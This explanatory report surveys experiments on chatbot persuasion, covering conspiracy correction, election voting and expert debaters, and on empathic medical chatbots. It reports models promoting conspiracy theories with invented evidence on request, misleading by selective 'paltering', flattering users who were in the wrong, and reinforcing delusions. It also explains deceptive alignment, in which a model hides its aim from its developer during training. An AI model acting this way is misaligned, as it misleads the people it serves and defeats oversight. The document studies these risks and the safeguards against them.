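Suppose the statement is that Canada should build more nuclear power stations, and both groups start at 50. If the treatment group ends at 62 and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 points, not 12, because the control group moved 2 points without hearing any argument. If the groups stand at 56 and 52 a month later, 4 of the 10 points have lasted.

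The control group matters most when researchers choose participants for their strong opinions. Someone who rates a conspiracy theory at 90 on a day of unusual conviction will probably rate it lower next time, even without talking to the chatbot. Without a control group, this drop, known as regression to the mean, would look like an effect of the chatbot.

Random assignment can also fail after the experiment starts. If people who dislike being argued with leave the treatment group, those who remain will seem easier to persuade than the public. Researchers therefore report how many people dropped out of each group. Many also preregister their experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data so that they cannot later pick whichever result looks best.

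### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

Much of the current work goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand challenged the idea that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. They suspected that earlier corrections had failed because the evidence was too general. In their experiments, believers described a theory and the evidence that had convinced them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. The control group talked to the model about something else.

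The conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent on average, for example from 80 to 64. The reduction lasted at least two months, and participants also became less inclined to believe theories they had not discussed. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

*Science*, which had published the paper, later issued a formal warning about it. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their participant-screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added spurious rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from the 2,190 reported in 2024, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent. The political scientist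 Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The finding therefore looks sound, although the original numbers should not be quoted.

The meaning of this result is less certain. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and he thought the chatbot had not addressed the needs behind the belief. A study carried by the website Brewminate found that people's beliefs softened when they were asked to reflect on them, with or without a chatbot, and that the believers who pose the greatest social problem might not respond. An unrelated conversation is an imperfect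 control for the effect of reflection, because it gives people no reason to keep thinking about their belief. A stricter control group would spend the same time writing out the case for and against the theory without a chatbot.

Members of the same group have extended the method. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) applied it to an old and deeply rooted prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied it to theories about current events, where a model has less settled evidence to draw on.

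### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran the largest experiments on the subject. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The researchers varied the model's size, its training, the information it was given about the participant and the strategy it was told to use.

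GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Information about the participant's background and views added only 0.43 points, although many commentators had feared this most. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently.

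Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws people out about their own experiences, both did worse than the simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

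This reduced accuracy. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when told to use information. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that lying was not what persuaded people. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the conspiracy experiments, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A more likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model told to keep producing facts runs out of good ones and continues with less accurate ones.

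Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would shift a participant's opinion most. With its help, the persuasive effect of a small, openly available model rose from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older version of GPT-4o. A safeguard that covers only the leading companies' products would not apply to such a system.

### Voters in three countries

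Rand and another group of colleagues, led by Hause Lin, tested chatbots during real election campaigns. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and rely on facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

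The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters less, by 2.3 points according to Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters*, or by 1.51 according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. Both figures are modest, but the pro-Harris effect was about four times that of the political advertisements researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.

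The Canadian experiment took place in the week before the April 2025 federal election. More than 1,500 voters talked to a chatbot that supported either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States, and it fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from using facts. A Polish experiment with 2,118 people produced shifts of a similar size. Americans may have been harder to persuade because most had held firm opinions of Trump for years, but this is a guess, since the researchers could not assign people to countries at random.

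A 10-point shift on such a scale can leave a vote unchanged, since someone who goes from 20 to 30 still intends to vote the other way. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States said their voting intention had changed, and that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. Changes of that size would decide a close constituency if every voter had the conversation, but no campaign reaches them all.

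In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more false claims, even though the instructions were the same for both sides. A developer who treats every party identically may therefore still mislead one party's supporters more than another's. Checking individual claims would not catch every misleading argument, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand observed in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

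### Chatbots against expert persuaders

None of this shows that a chatbot persuades better than a capable person with the same amount of time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in preregistered experiments. British participants held live text conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey-takers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most could win prizes of up to £1,000.

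| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
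| AI models | Written instructions | About 12.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They learned to make about 50% more claims, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked much better. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 correlation that information matters, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. It still does not isolate the effect of the number of claims, since shorter and slower replies also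 give people more time to think of objections.

In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, could persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 7 pence more after talking to the canvassers and about 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

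The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about policy, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. On these figures, a campaign would gain far more from a conversation in the week before a vote than from one the previous year.

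### The same skill, used to mislead

If chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of relevant information, they should be able to promote a false belief about as well as they correct one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. Everyone the model had deceived received a correction before leaving.

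| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the directions could be due to chance. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, because the ordinary model argued for a conspiracy theory as readily as the altered one. In the experiment with the altered model, participants also rated its arguments for the theory as stronger than its arguments against, and found it more collaborative when it was misleading them. This is understandable, since the chatbot arguing against the theory had to disagree with something they half believed.

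People do not seem able to protect themselves by spotting the false claims. In the 2026 comparison with expert persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The instruction to be accurate cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left the corrections almost as effective as before. The supply of true claims may explain why accuracy made such a difference here, despite the finding that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. A model can find plenty of accurate evidence on either side of an argument about rail fares or income tax, so being accurate barely weakens its argument. There is much less accurate evidence that the moon landing was faked. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed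 to promote a theory truthfully, it failed to do so, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing the other way.

Even when the model followed the instruction to be accurate, it still raised belief somewhat by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Researchers call this paltering. For example, a chatbot might say that a government once kept a medical experiment secret, that it now runs a vaccination programme, and that officials have declined to release some documents. A fact-checker who looked at each statement separately could find all three true.

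Someone running a disinformation campaign will not tell a chatbot to be truthful, so the developer has to build that constraint into the model. Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Three complied in most conversations and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Anyone able to retrain an openly available model can still avoid such a constraint.

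Correcting false claims afterwards looks more promising. When a second chatbot rebutted those made by the altered GPT-4o, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and reached everyone in the group. A fact-checker outside the laboratory would rarely know what a private chatbot had told someone, let alone be able to reply so quickly.

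The researchers also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the models argued against the theories, the share of people willing to post in favour of them fell by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theories raised that share by less than 9 points with each of the four models, and none of those increases was statistically clear. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of false beliefs. However, participants only said whether they would post, and the researchers had good ethical reasons not to let them publish conspiracy theories.

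The experiments had no control group, because earlier ones had found almost no change among people who talked about something unrelated. If reflecting on a theory is enough to lower belief in it, this omission biases the comparison between arguments for and against the theories. If reflection alone lowered belief by 3 points, for example, the altered GPT-4o's arguments against the theories would have lowered it by only about 9 points and its arguments in favour would have raised it by nearly 17, which would make chatbots better at misleading than at correcting.

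### Correcting misconceptions in English and French

Five of the seven members of Jean-François Godbout's CIFAR team, including Godbout, worked on those experiments with conspiracy theories. They found that a chatbot can correct a false belief held by an English-speaking American. Their new project adds Canada's two main language communities, a wider range of misconceptions, and an attempt to turn the results into something the public can use.

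A model may make more mistakes in French, particularly about Québec politics or history, because it learned from less French text. French-speaking participants might also respond differently to the same argument. To separate these effects, the team would need to measure both the accuracy of the chatbot's claims and the change in participants' beliefs in each language. If corrections worked less well in French and the claims were also less accurate, the remedy would probably be a better model. If the claims were equally accurate, the team would have to look to the audience or the style of the argument for an explanation.

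A difference between the languages will be much harder to detect than an effect in either one. Suppose the team recruits 2,000 people, half of them French-speaking, and assigns half of each group to a control conversation. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 20 points, an effect of 12 points would be clear in both languages. But the experiment would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the languages only if that difference were about 5 points or more. Even if the experiment found no significant difference, corrections could still work a third less well in French.

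The earlier experiments also bear on the ethics of tailoring answers to a person's cognitive style, because they used two kinds of tailoring. In 2024, the chatbot answered the evidence that had convinced each believer, as a good teacher would. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, some models adapted to facts about the person, such as age, party and prior attitude, which increased persuasion by less than half a point. If tailoring to cognitive style adds as little, it would have hardly any benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy.

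The project will apply its findings to open-source fact-checking tools, including Veracity, and to lessons in critical thinking. Davidson calls the intended result "epistemic companions", AI tools that help people judge what to believe. Researchers can assign participants to talk to a fact-checking chatbot, but members of the public have to choose to open one, a difficulty that an experiment can hide. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so the people most likely to use such a tool may also be those a dishonest chatbot could most easily mislead. The lessons would have to contend with the finding that people mostly fail to notice false claims during a conversation. Teaching them to check a claim afterwards in another source may be more realistic than teaching them to sense that something is wrong.

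### Repeated conversations

Nearly all the results so far come from a single conversation, or from several conversations on different subjects, but people tend to return to the same chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues named repeated conversation as a priority for future research after they saw how far the effects they had measured had faded. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik's project examines it.

Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and 40 per cent of the shift remains a month later. If that person has a similar conversation every month, and each has its full effect, the total shift will settle at nearly 17 points just after each conversation and nearly 7 just before the next. If people instead grow bored or suspicious, or have already heard the best arguments, later conversations will add less and the total shift will stay closer to that from a single conversation. No existing experiment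 shows which case is closer to the truth.

Davidson does not list the groups that Sevi and Mekik will use, but a design that could separate familiarity with the chatbot from personalisation would need at least four:

| Group | Conversations | Same chatbot each time? | Uses earlier conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | Not applicable | No |
| B | Several | No, a new one each time | No |
| C | Several | Yes | No |
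| D | Several | Yes | Yes |

The difference between B and A would show the effect of hearing more arguments, C minus B the effect of familiarity, and D minus C the effect of personalisation. If the final shifts were 5, 8, 9 and 9 points, hearing more arguments would account for three points of the four-point increase, familiarity for one, and personalisation for none. Leaving out group B would save money, but the effect of hearing more arguments would then be attributed to familiarity. Group C is awkward to run because a chatbot that greets someone as an old acquaintance but has no record of what they said may seem less familiar than a new one.

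Hackenburg and colleagues found a small effect of personalisation in 2025, but they gave their models only a short profile and a statement of the participant's views. Several weeks of conversation would reveal much more, including which arguments had already worked on that person, so the 2025 result may not predict what the project will find. The project will also look for spillover, such as a conversation about one policy changing opinions on others.

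Bringing participants back for several waves is expensive, and some may not return. If 15 per cent of the remaining sample dropped out between consecutive waves of a four-wave study, 61 per cent would be left at the end. Those who stayed would probably be people who enjoy talking to chatbots, and if the repeated conversations drove the others away, the groups would no longer be comparable. The team can limit this problem by asking everyone to return for the surveys, including people who have stopped talking to the chatbot, and by counting them in the group to which they were first assigned.

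### A second AI as a safeguard

Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson are starting with a safeguard for public decisions that people make with an AI's advice, such as a consultation on a city's transport plan. Human reviewers may be too slow to catch a biased answer before someone acts on it, so they propose a "red-team" AI that looks for biased information in another system's output and counters it in real time. Unlike usual red teaming, it would operate while people are using the system.

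The conspiracy experiments give some reason to expect this to work, since a second chatbot reversed the first one's effect. They also suggest that the second chatbot must be able to supply missing context, because one that only marks false statements will miss paltering. For example, a chatbot might correctly say that a new bus lane would remove 200 parking spaces but leave out that most of them stand empty. Deciding which omissions matter is partly a political judgement, so the safeguard could have a bias of its own.

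Wynes and Johnson will therefore need to test the safeguard on good advice as well as bad. Suppose a biased AI moves people 10 points towards a bad option, and the safeguard cuts that to 3. If the safeguard also cuts an honest AI's influence from 10 points to 3, it is making people discount all AI advice, which a cheap printed warning might also do. If the honest AI still moves people 9 points, the safeguard is helping them tell good advice from bad.

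It would also be useful to compare the red-team AI with a much simpler measure, limiting the length and speed of replies. This limit reduced AI's persuasiveness to that of coached debaters without anyone having to decide what was true. It would also weaken honest explanations and might annoy people who want a full answer, so a designer might use it for unsolicited political messages but not for a tool that people consult for information.

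The team will use survey experiments and deliberative mini-publics. A mini-public is a small panel of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and make a recommendation. Panels resemble real public decision-making more closely than an individual at a screen does, because members can challenge or spread a claim that somebody repeats from a chatbot. For example, a persuasive member who has accepted a false figure from the AI may convince members who never talked to it.

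Panels yield less statistical information than their size suggests because their members influence each other and end up with similar opinions. Ten panels of 12 people have 120 members, but if differences between panels accounted for a fifth of the variation in final opinions, those members would provide about as much information as 38 people questioned separately. On a Catalyst grant, the panels are more likely to reveal how a safeguard succeeds or fails in discussion than to measure its average effect, which the survey experiments can do.

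### From the survey to ordinary life

Participants in these experiments were paid, which casts more doubt on how often persuasion would happen outside a study than on whether it is possible. In the 2025 experiments, people chose to continue for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, although they could have stopped after two exchanges and still received their fee. But they had already signed up for a study and set the time aside, whereas someone who receives an unsolicited political message on a phone can delete it after one line. Multiplying an experimental effect by the number of voters in a country would therefore greatly exaggerate what a campaign could achieve.

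The experiments mostly measure opinions that participants report, sometimes minutes after a chatbot has tried to persuade them. Some participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Effects that last for months are hard to explain that way, and the donations to Save the Children show that AI can change behaviour when a pound is at stake. Nobody has shown that it changes votes. In countries that allow it, researchers could check official records to see whether participants voted, but the secret ballot hides whom they voted for.

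The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers. A chatbot that persuades better than a canvasser may still have less influence than a voter's sister or family doctor, and it may matter little if it replaces an equally misleading advertisement. But a chatbot that someone has consulted daily for a year is no longer quite a stranger, and studying how such a relationship affects trust requires a different kind of experiment.

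Some findings have carried over to newer models better than others. Information was the main source of persuasion in 2025, and still appeared to be in 2026 with newer models from four companies. Findings about whether a model will mislead people on request have not carried over, since GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories when asked and GPT-5.2 mostly did not. These findings need to be retested with each new model. Many of the tests would not need new participants, because researchers can give the new model the old instructions and count how often it complies and how many of its claims are false.

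## Experiments on trust and artificial empathy

A chatbot can influence people by seeming to care about them, even if it makes no argument. Michael Inzlicht's CIFAR project, "Performative empathy and deceptive alignment", concerns medical chatbots whose caring tone may lead patients to trust advice they should question. According to Davidson, Inzlicht will run large-scale experiments to find which features of a reply produce inappropriate trust, and then help design "circuit breakers" to limit the harm.

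### Two meanings of "deceptive alignment"

Performative empathy is expressing concern without feeling it. A chatbot that tells a patient "that must have been frightening" is using words that usually fit the situation. Tired nurses sometimes do the same, and their patients may still feel better. Davidson accepts that AI-generated empathy can improve clinical conversations, but she warns that it can also manipulate patients' trust and weaken medical judgement, which she calls deceptive alignment.

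AI safety researchers normally use that term differently, to mean a model that has acquired an aim its developer did not intend and behaves well during training so that the developer will not train the aim away. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a safety researcher told several audiences, including one at Anthropic, that most of the existential risk from AI probably comes from such models.

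Deception in the technical sense requires a model to have a hidden aim and mislead its developer. A caring chatbot might instead mislead a patient without having any aim. It may behave the same way in a test and in a clinic, so a researcher who compared the two, or searched the model's internal workings for a hidden aim, would find nothing wrong. If a company chose the caring tone to keep customers, any deception would be the company's.

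The borrowed term "deceptive alignment" therefore does more harm than good, because someone who read that Inzlicht had found it in medical chatbots could easily conclude that the chatbots were plotting. A better technical comparison is sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter people and agree with them, which they can learn from training on users' ratings. *In praise of empathic AI*, an earlier paper by Inzlicht and his co-authors, used the more neutral phrase "expressions of empathy" and left aside whether the empathy was real.

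### Who seems more caring

Inzlicht's earlier experiments suggest that chatbots are good at expressing care. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht gave 556 people short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. Participants rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5.

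| Experiment | Participants | Human writers | AI's rating | Humans' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Five ordinary people, the most compassionate of ten | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 197 | The same five | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 247 | Five crisis-line volunteers | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis-line volunteers | 3.91 | 3.41 |

Labelling the replies reduced the AI's advantage without removing it. In the third experiment, the gap was 0.83 points when participants did not know who had written each reply, and 0.38 when they did. The AI did best with accounts of bad experiences, which are what a medical chatbot would mostly receive.

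The comparison with experts is less impressive than the paper's title implies. The crisis-line volunteers had trained to help people by telephone, where they can listen, pause and ask questions, but in the experiment they wrote a single reply to a stranger's story. There were only five volunteers, and raters found their replies no more compassionate than those of the five ordinary writers. The raters were also onlookers, and a person in distress might react differently to the replies.

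Clinical studies have produced similar results. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, covers eight studies that measured empathy. In most of them, the models' replies seemed at least as empathetic as physicians', and in one there was no significant difference. In the best-known study, clinicians judged answers to 195 patients' questions from an online forum. They considered 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the physicians'. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, and a doctor answering strangers on a forum has little reason to write at length. In another study, 64 patients rated the empathy of ChatGPT's answers at an average of 4.18 out of 5, and that of expert physicians' answers at 2.70.

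People still tend to choose empathy from a human when they can. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, repeatedly let participants choose between a reply from a person and one from GPT-4o, both honestly labelled. In the first three of their four studies, participants chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by nearly 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, and thought the AI had put in more effort. With better human writers, the gap in ratings shrank to about 0.2 points.

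Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so those ratings are not a randomised comparison. Someone who picked the AI for a sprained ankle and a person for a bereavement gave the AI the easier task. The preference for humans may also do little to protect patients, because a clinic that installs a chatbot to save money makes the choice for them.

Not everyone likes a chatbot that expresses empathy. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a small study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one participant found its mimicry of empathy annoying, while another called its message kind. An average effect of tone could hide opposite reactions like these.

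### Warmth and flattery

None of these studies shows that a caring tone makes people follow bad advice. The nearest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also approved of the act in 47 per cent of statements describing harmful behaviour, such as forging a signature.

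Their headline figure, that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than humans do, seems to mean percentage points, because it appears to include the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero and a relative increase would be impossible to calculate. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. This probably also means points, which would put the models' rate at about 87 per cent, rather than the 58 per cent that a relative increase would give.

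Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. Those whose model took their side were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

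The experiments had no neutral group, so the one-point gap does not show how much harm flattery does. The critical model could have caused the entire gap by making people less confident. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

For Inzlicht, their most important result is that a warmer tone had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or on their willingness to make amends. In the experiment, which involved 804 people, they varied the warmth of a reply separately from its verdict on the user's behaviour. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," Cinoo Lee told reporters, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

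This is evidence against the idea that a caring tone alone distorts judgement, but not decisive evidence. Participants read one reply about an imaginary quarrel, and an experiment of that size could easily have missed an effect of a third of a point. Patients may also rely more on how an adviser sounds, because they often cannot check medical advice themselves.

The experiments also give a reason to doubt questionnaires about trust. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The first group trusted the reply less but was influenced just as strongly. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reported that participants also rated flattering and critical models as equally objective. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people chatted with a friendly AI for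 five days and, in a comparison condition, kept a journal. Their average rating of technology's empathy was 67.8 after the chats and 51.6 after the journal, but their trust in chatbots was almost the same, at 3.30 and 3.25. Asking patients how much they trust a chatbot will therefore not show whether they follow its mistakes. To learn that, researchers need to give them good and bad advice and record what they accept.

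### Separating trust from judgement

Researchers can analyse such records with signal detection theory. It assumes that each piece of advice seems sound to the user to some degree, that correct advice seems sounder on average, and that the user accepts advice whose apparent soundness exceeds some threshold. The analysis requires the hit rate, which is the share of correct advice that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts.

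A function called z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on the bell-shaped normal curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Two measures follow:

- d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)
- c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the user tells correct advice from wrong. A user who accepts both equally often has a d′ of 0. The second, c, measures the user's threshold for accepting advice. It is 0 for a user with no leaning either way, positive for one inclined to reject advice and negative for one inclined to accept it.

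Suppose a user accepts 84 per cent of correct advice and 16 per cent of wrong advice from a plainly worded chatbot. The z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. When the chatbot uses a warm tone, the same user accepts 93 per cent of the correct advice and 31 per cent of the wrong. The z values are then about 1.5 and −0.5. d′ is still 2, so the user is no worse at telling good advice from bad, but c has fallen to −0.5, which means the warm tone has made the user more trusting.

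| Invented case | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tone | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Warm tone, more trust | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Warm tone, poorer judgement | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |

In both warm cases the user accepts nearly twice as much wrong advice, so counting only those mistakes would not distinguish the two cases, which need different remedies. In the second row, a warning that makes an over-trusting user more cautious would undo the change. In the third, a warning would also make the user reject more good advice, so a better remedy would be something that helps the user judge, such as a source or a second opinion.

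Greater trust is not always harmful. If 900 of every 1,000 pieces of advice are correct, the user in the first row rejects 144 good ones and accepts 16 bad ones, a total of 160 mistakes. With the warm tone in the second row, the user rejects 63 good ones and accepts 31 bad ones, a total of 94. Rejecting good advice can also do harm. *AI in Psychotherapy* points out that patients who do not trust their carers may neglect their health or abandon treatment. On these figures, the warm tone does more harm than good only if following a wrong piece of advice is more than about five times as bad as ignoring a correct one. That might be so for advice on the dose of a blood thinner, but it is unlikely for advice on a skin cream.

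To measure d′, Inzlicht would have to write each piece of advice once and then reword it in both tones, because a model told to sound caring may also change what it recommends. Each participant would need to see a fair number of correct and incorrect items. A participant who accepts 20 out of 20 correct items has a hit rate of 100 per cent, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust such scores or pool many people's answers.

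The earlier experiments cannot provide these numbers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked participants how compassionate a reply was, but not whether they would act on it. In Cheng and colleagues' imaginary quarrels, the user was always in the wrong, so it is unclear whether participants would have accepted deserved approval as readily.

### What a circuit breaker would have to detect

Davidson does not define the project's circuit breakers. The name suggests the rule that stock exchanges use to suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount. That rule is easy to apply because prices are public. A chatbot displays no equivalent measure of misplaced trust, so designers would have to choose a different trigger.

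Tone is the easiest trigger to recognise, but a caring tone does no harm when the advice is right, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiment a neutral tone had no detectable effect on how people judged their own behaviour. Wrong advice would be a much better trigger, but a program that could reliably recognise it could simply correct it, whatever the tone.

The stakes of the question are a more practical trigger. When a patient asks whether to stop taking a drug or ignore a chest pain, the chatbot could show its source and pass the question to a clinician. This would limit the consequences of trusting the chatbot too much, though it would not reveal whether the patient did.

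Any such breaker also makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 conversations contain dangerous advice, and a breaker catches 90 per cent of them but also interrupts 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will stop 90 dangerous conversations and 495 harmless ones. About five in six interruptions will be unnecessary, so staff may start to dismiss them. If the breaker operates only in the 500 conversations with the highest stakes, and 50 of those are dangerous, two-thirds of its interruptions will be justified, but it will catch only 45 of the 100 dangerous conversations.

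A regulator could also use a breaker on a whole product by giving volunteers simulated consultations that contained deliberate errors, and suspending the chatbot if the volunteers accepted too many. Cheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper audit before release, which would measure how often a model endorses harmful behaviour. It would need no volunteers, but it would miss errors that became dangerous only because of how patients responded to them.

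### Long use and vulnerable patients

Trust may grow or fade over months of use, but one large experiment on extended use lasted only four weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, some of whom worked for OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

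Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of time, and the two preregistered questions in the companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, concerned only voice and topic. Their analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but an event during the study, such as a divorce, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the study had no comparison group that did not use a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the season.

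The result for the expressive voice is the most relevant to Inzlicht. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those who used the expressive voice were less dependent on it than those who used text. But the expressive voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. Because the analysis compares people at equal amounts of time, it leaves out this effect, which is one of the main ways a warm voice could do harm.

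Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, and even less about people who are confused or seriously ill. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on an analysis of conversations in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the analysis covered people who already had delusions, it cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether these people would have got worse anyway.

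Researchers cannot ethically fill this gap by giving vulnerable patients wrong medical advice in a kind voice. They could vary the tone of advice that a clinician had checked, but that would measure only the hit rate, and d′ also requires the false-alarm rate. Healthy volunteers can judge wrong advice about invented illnesses, but they have nothing to lose by accepting it.

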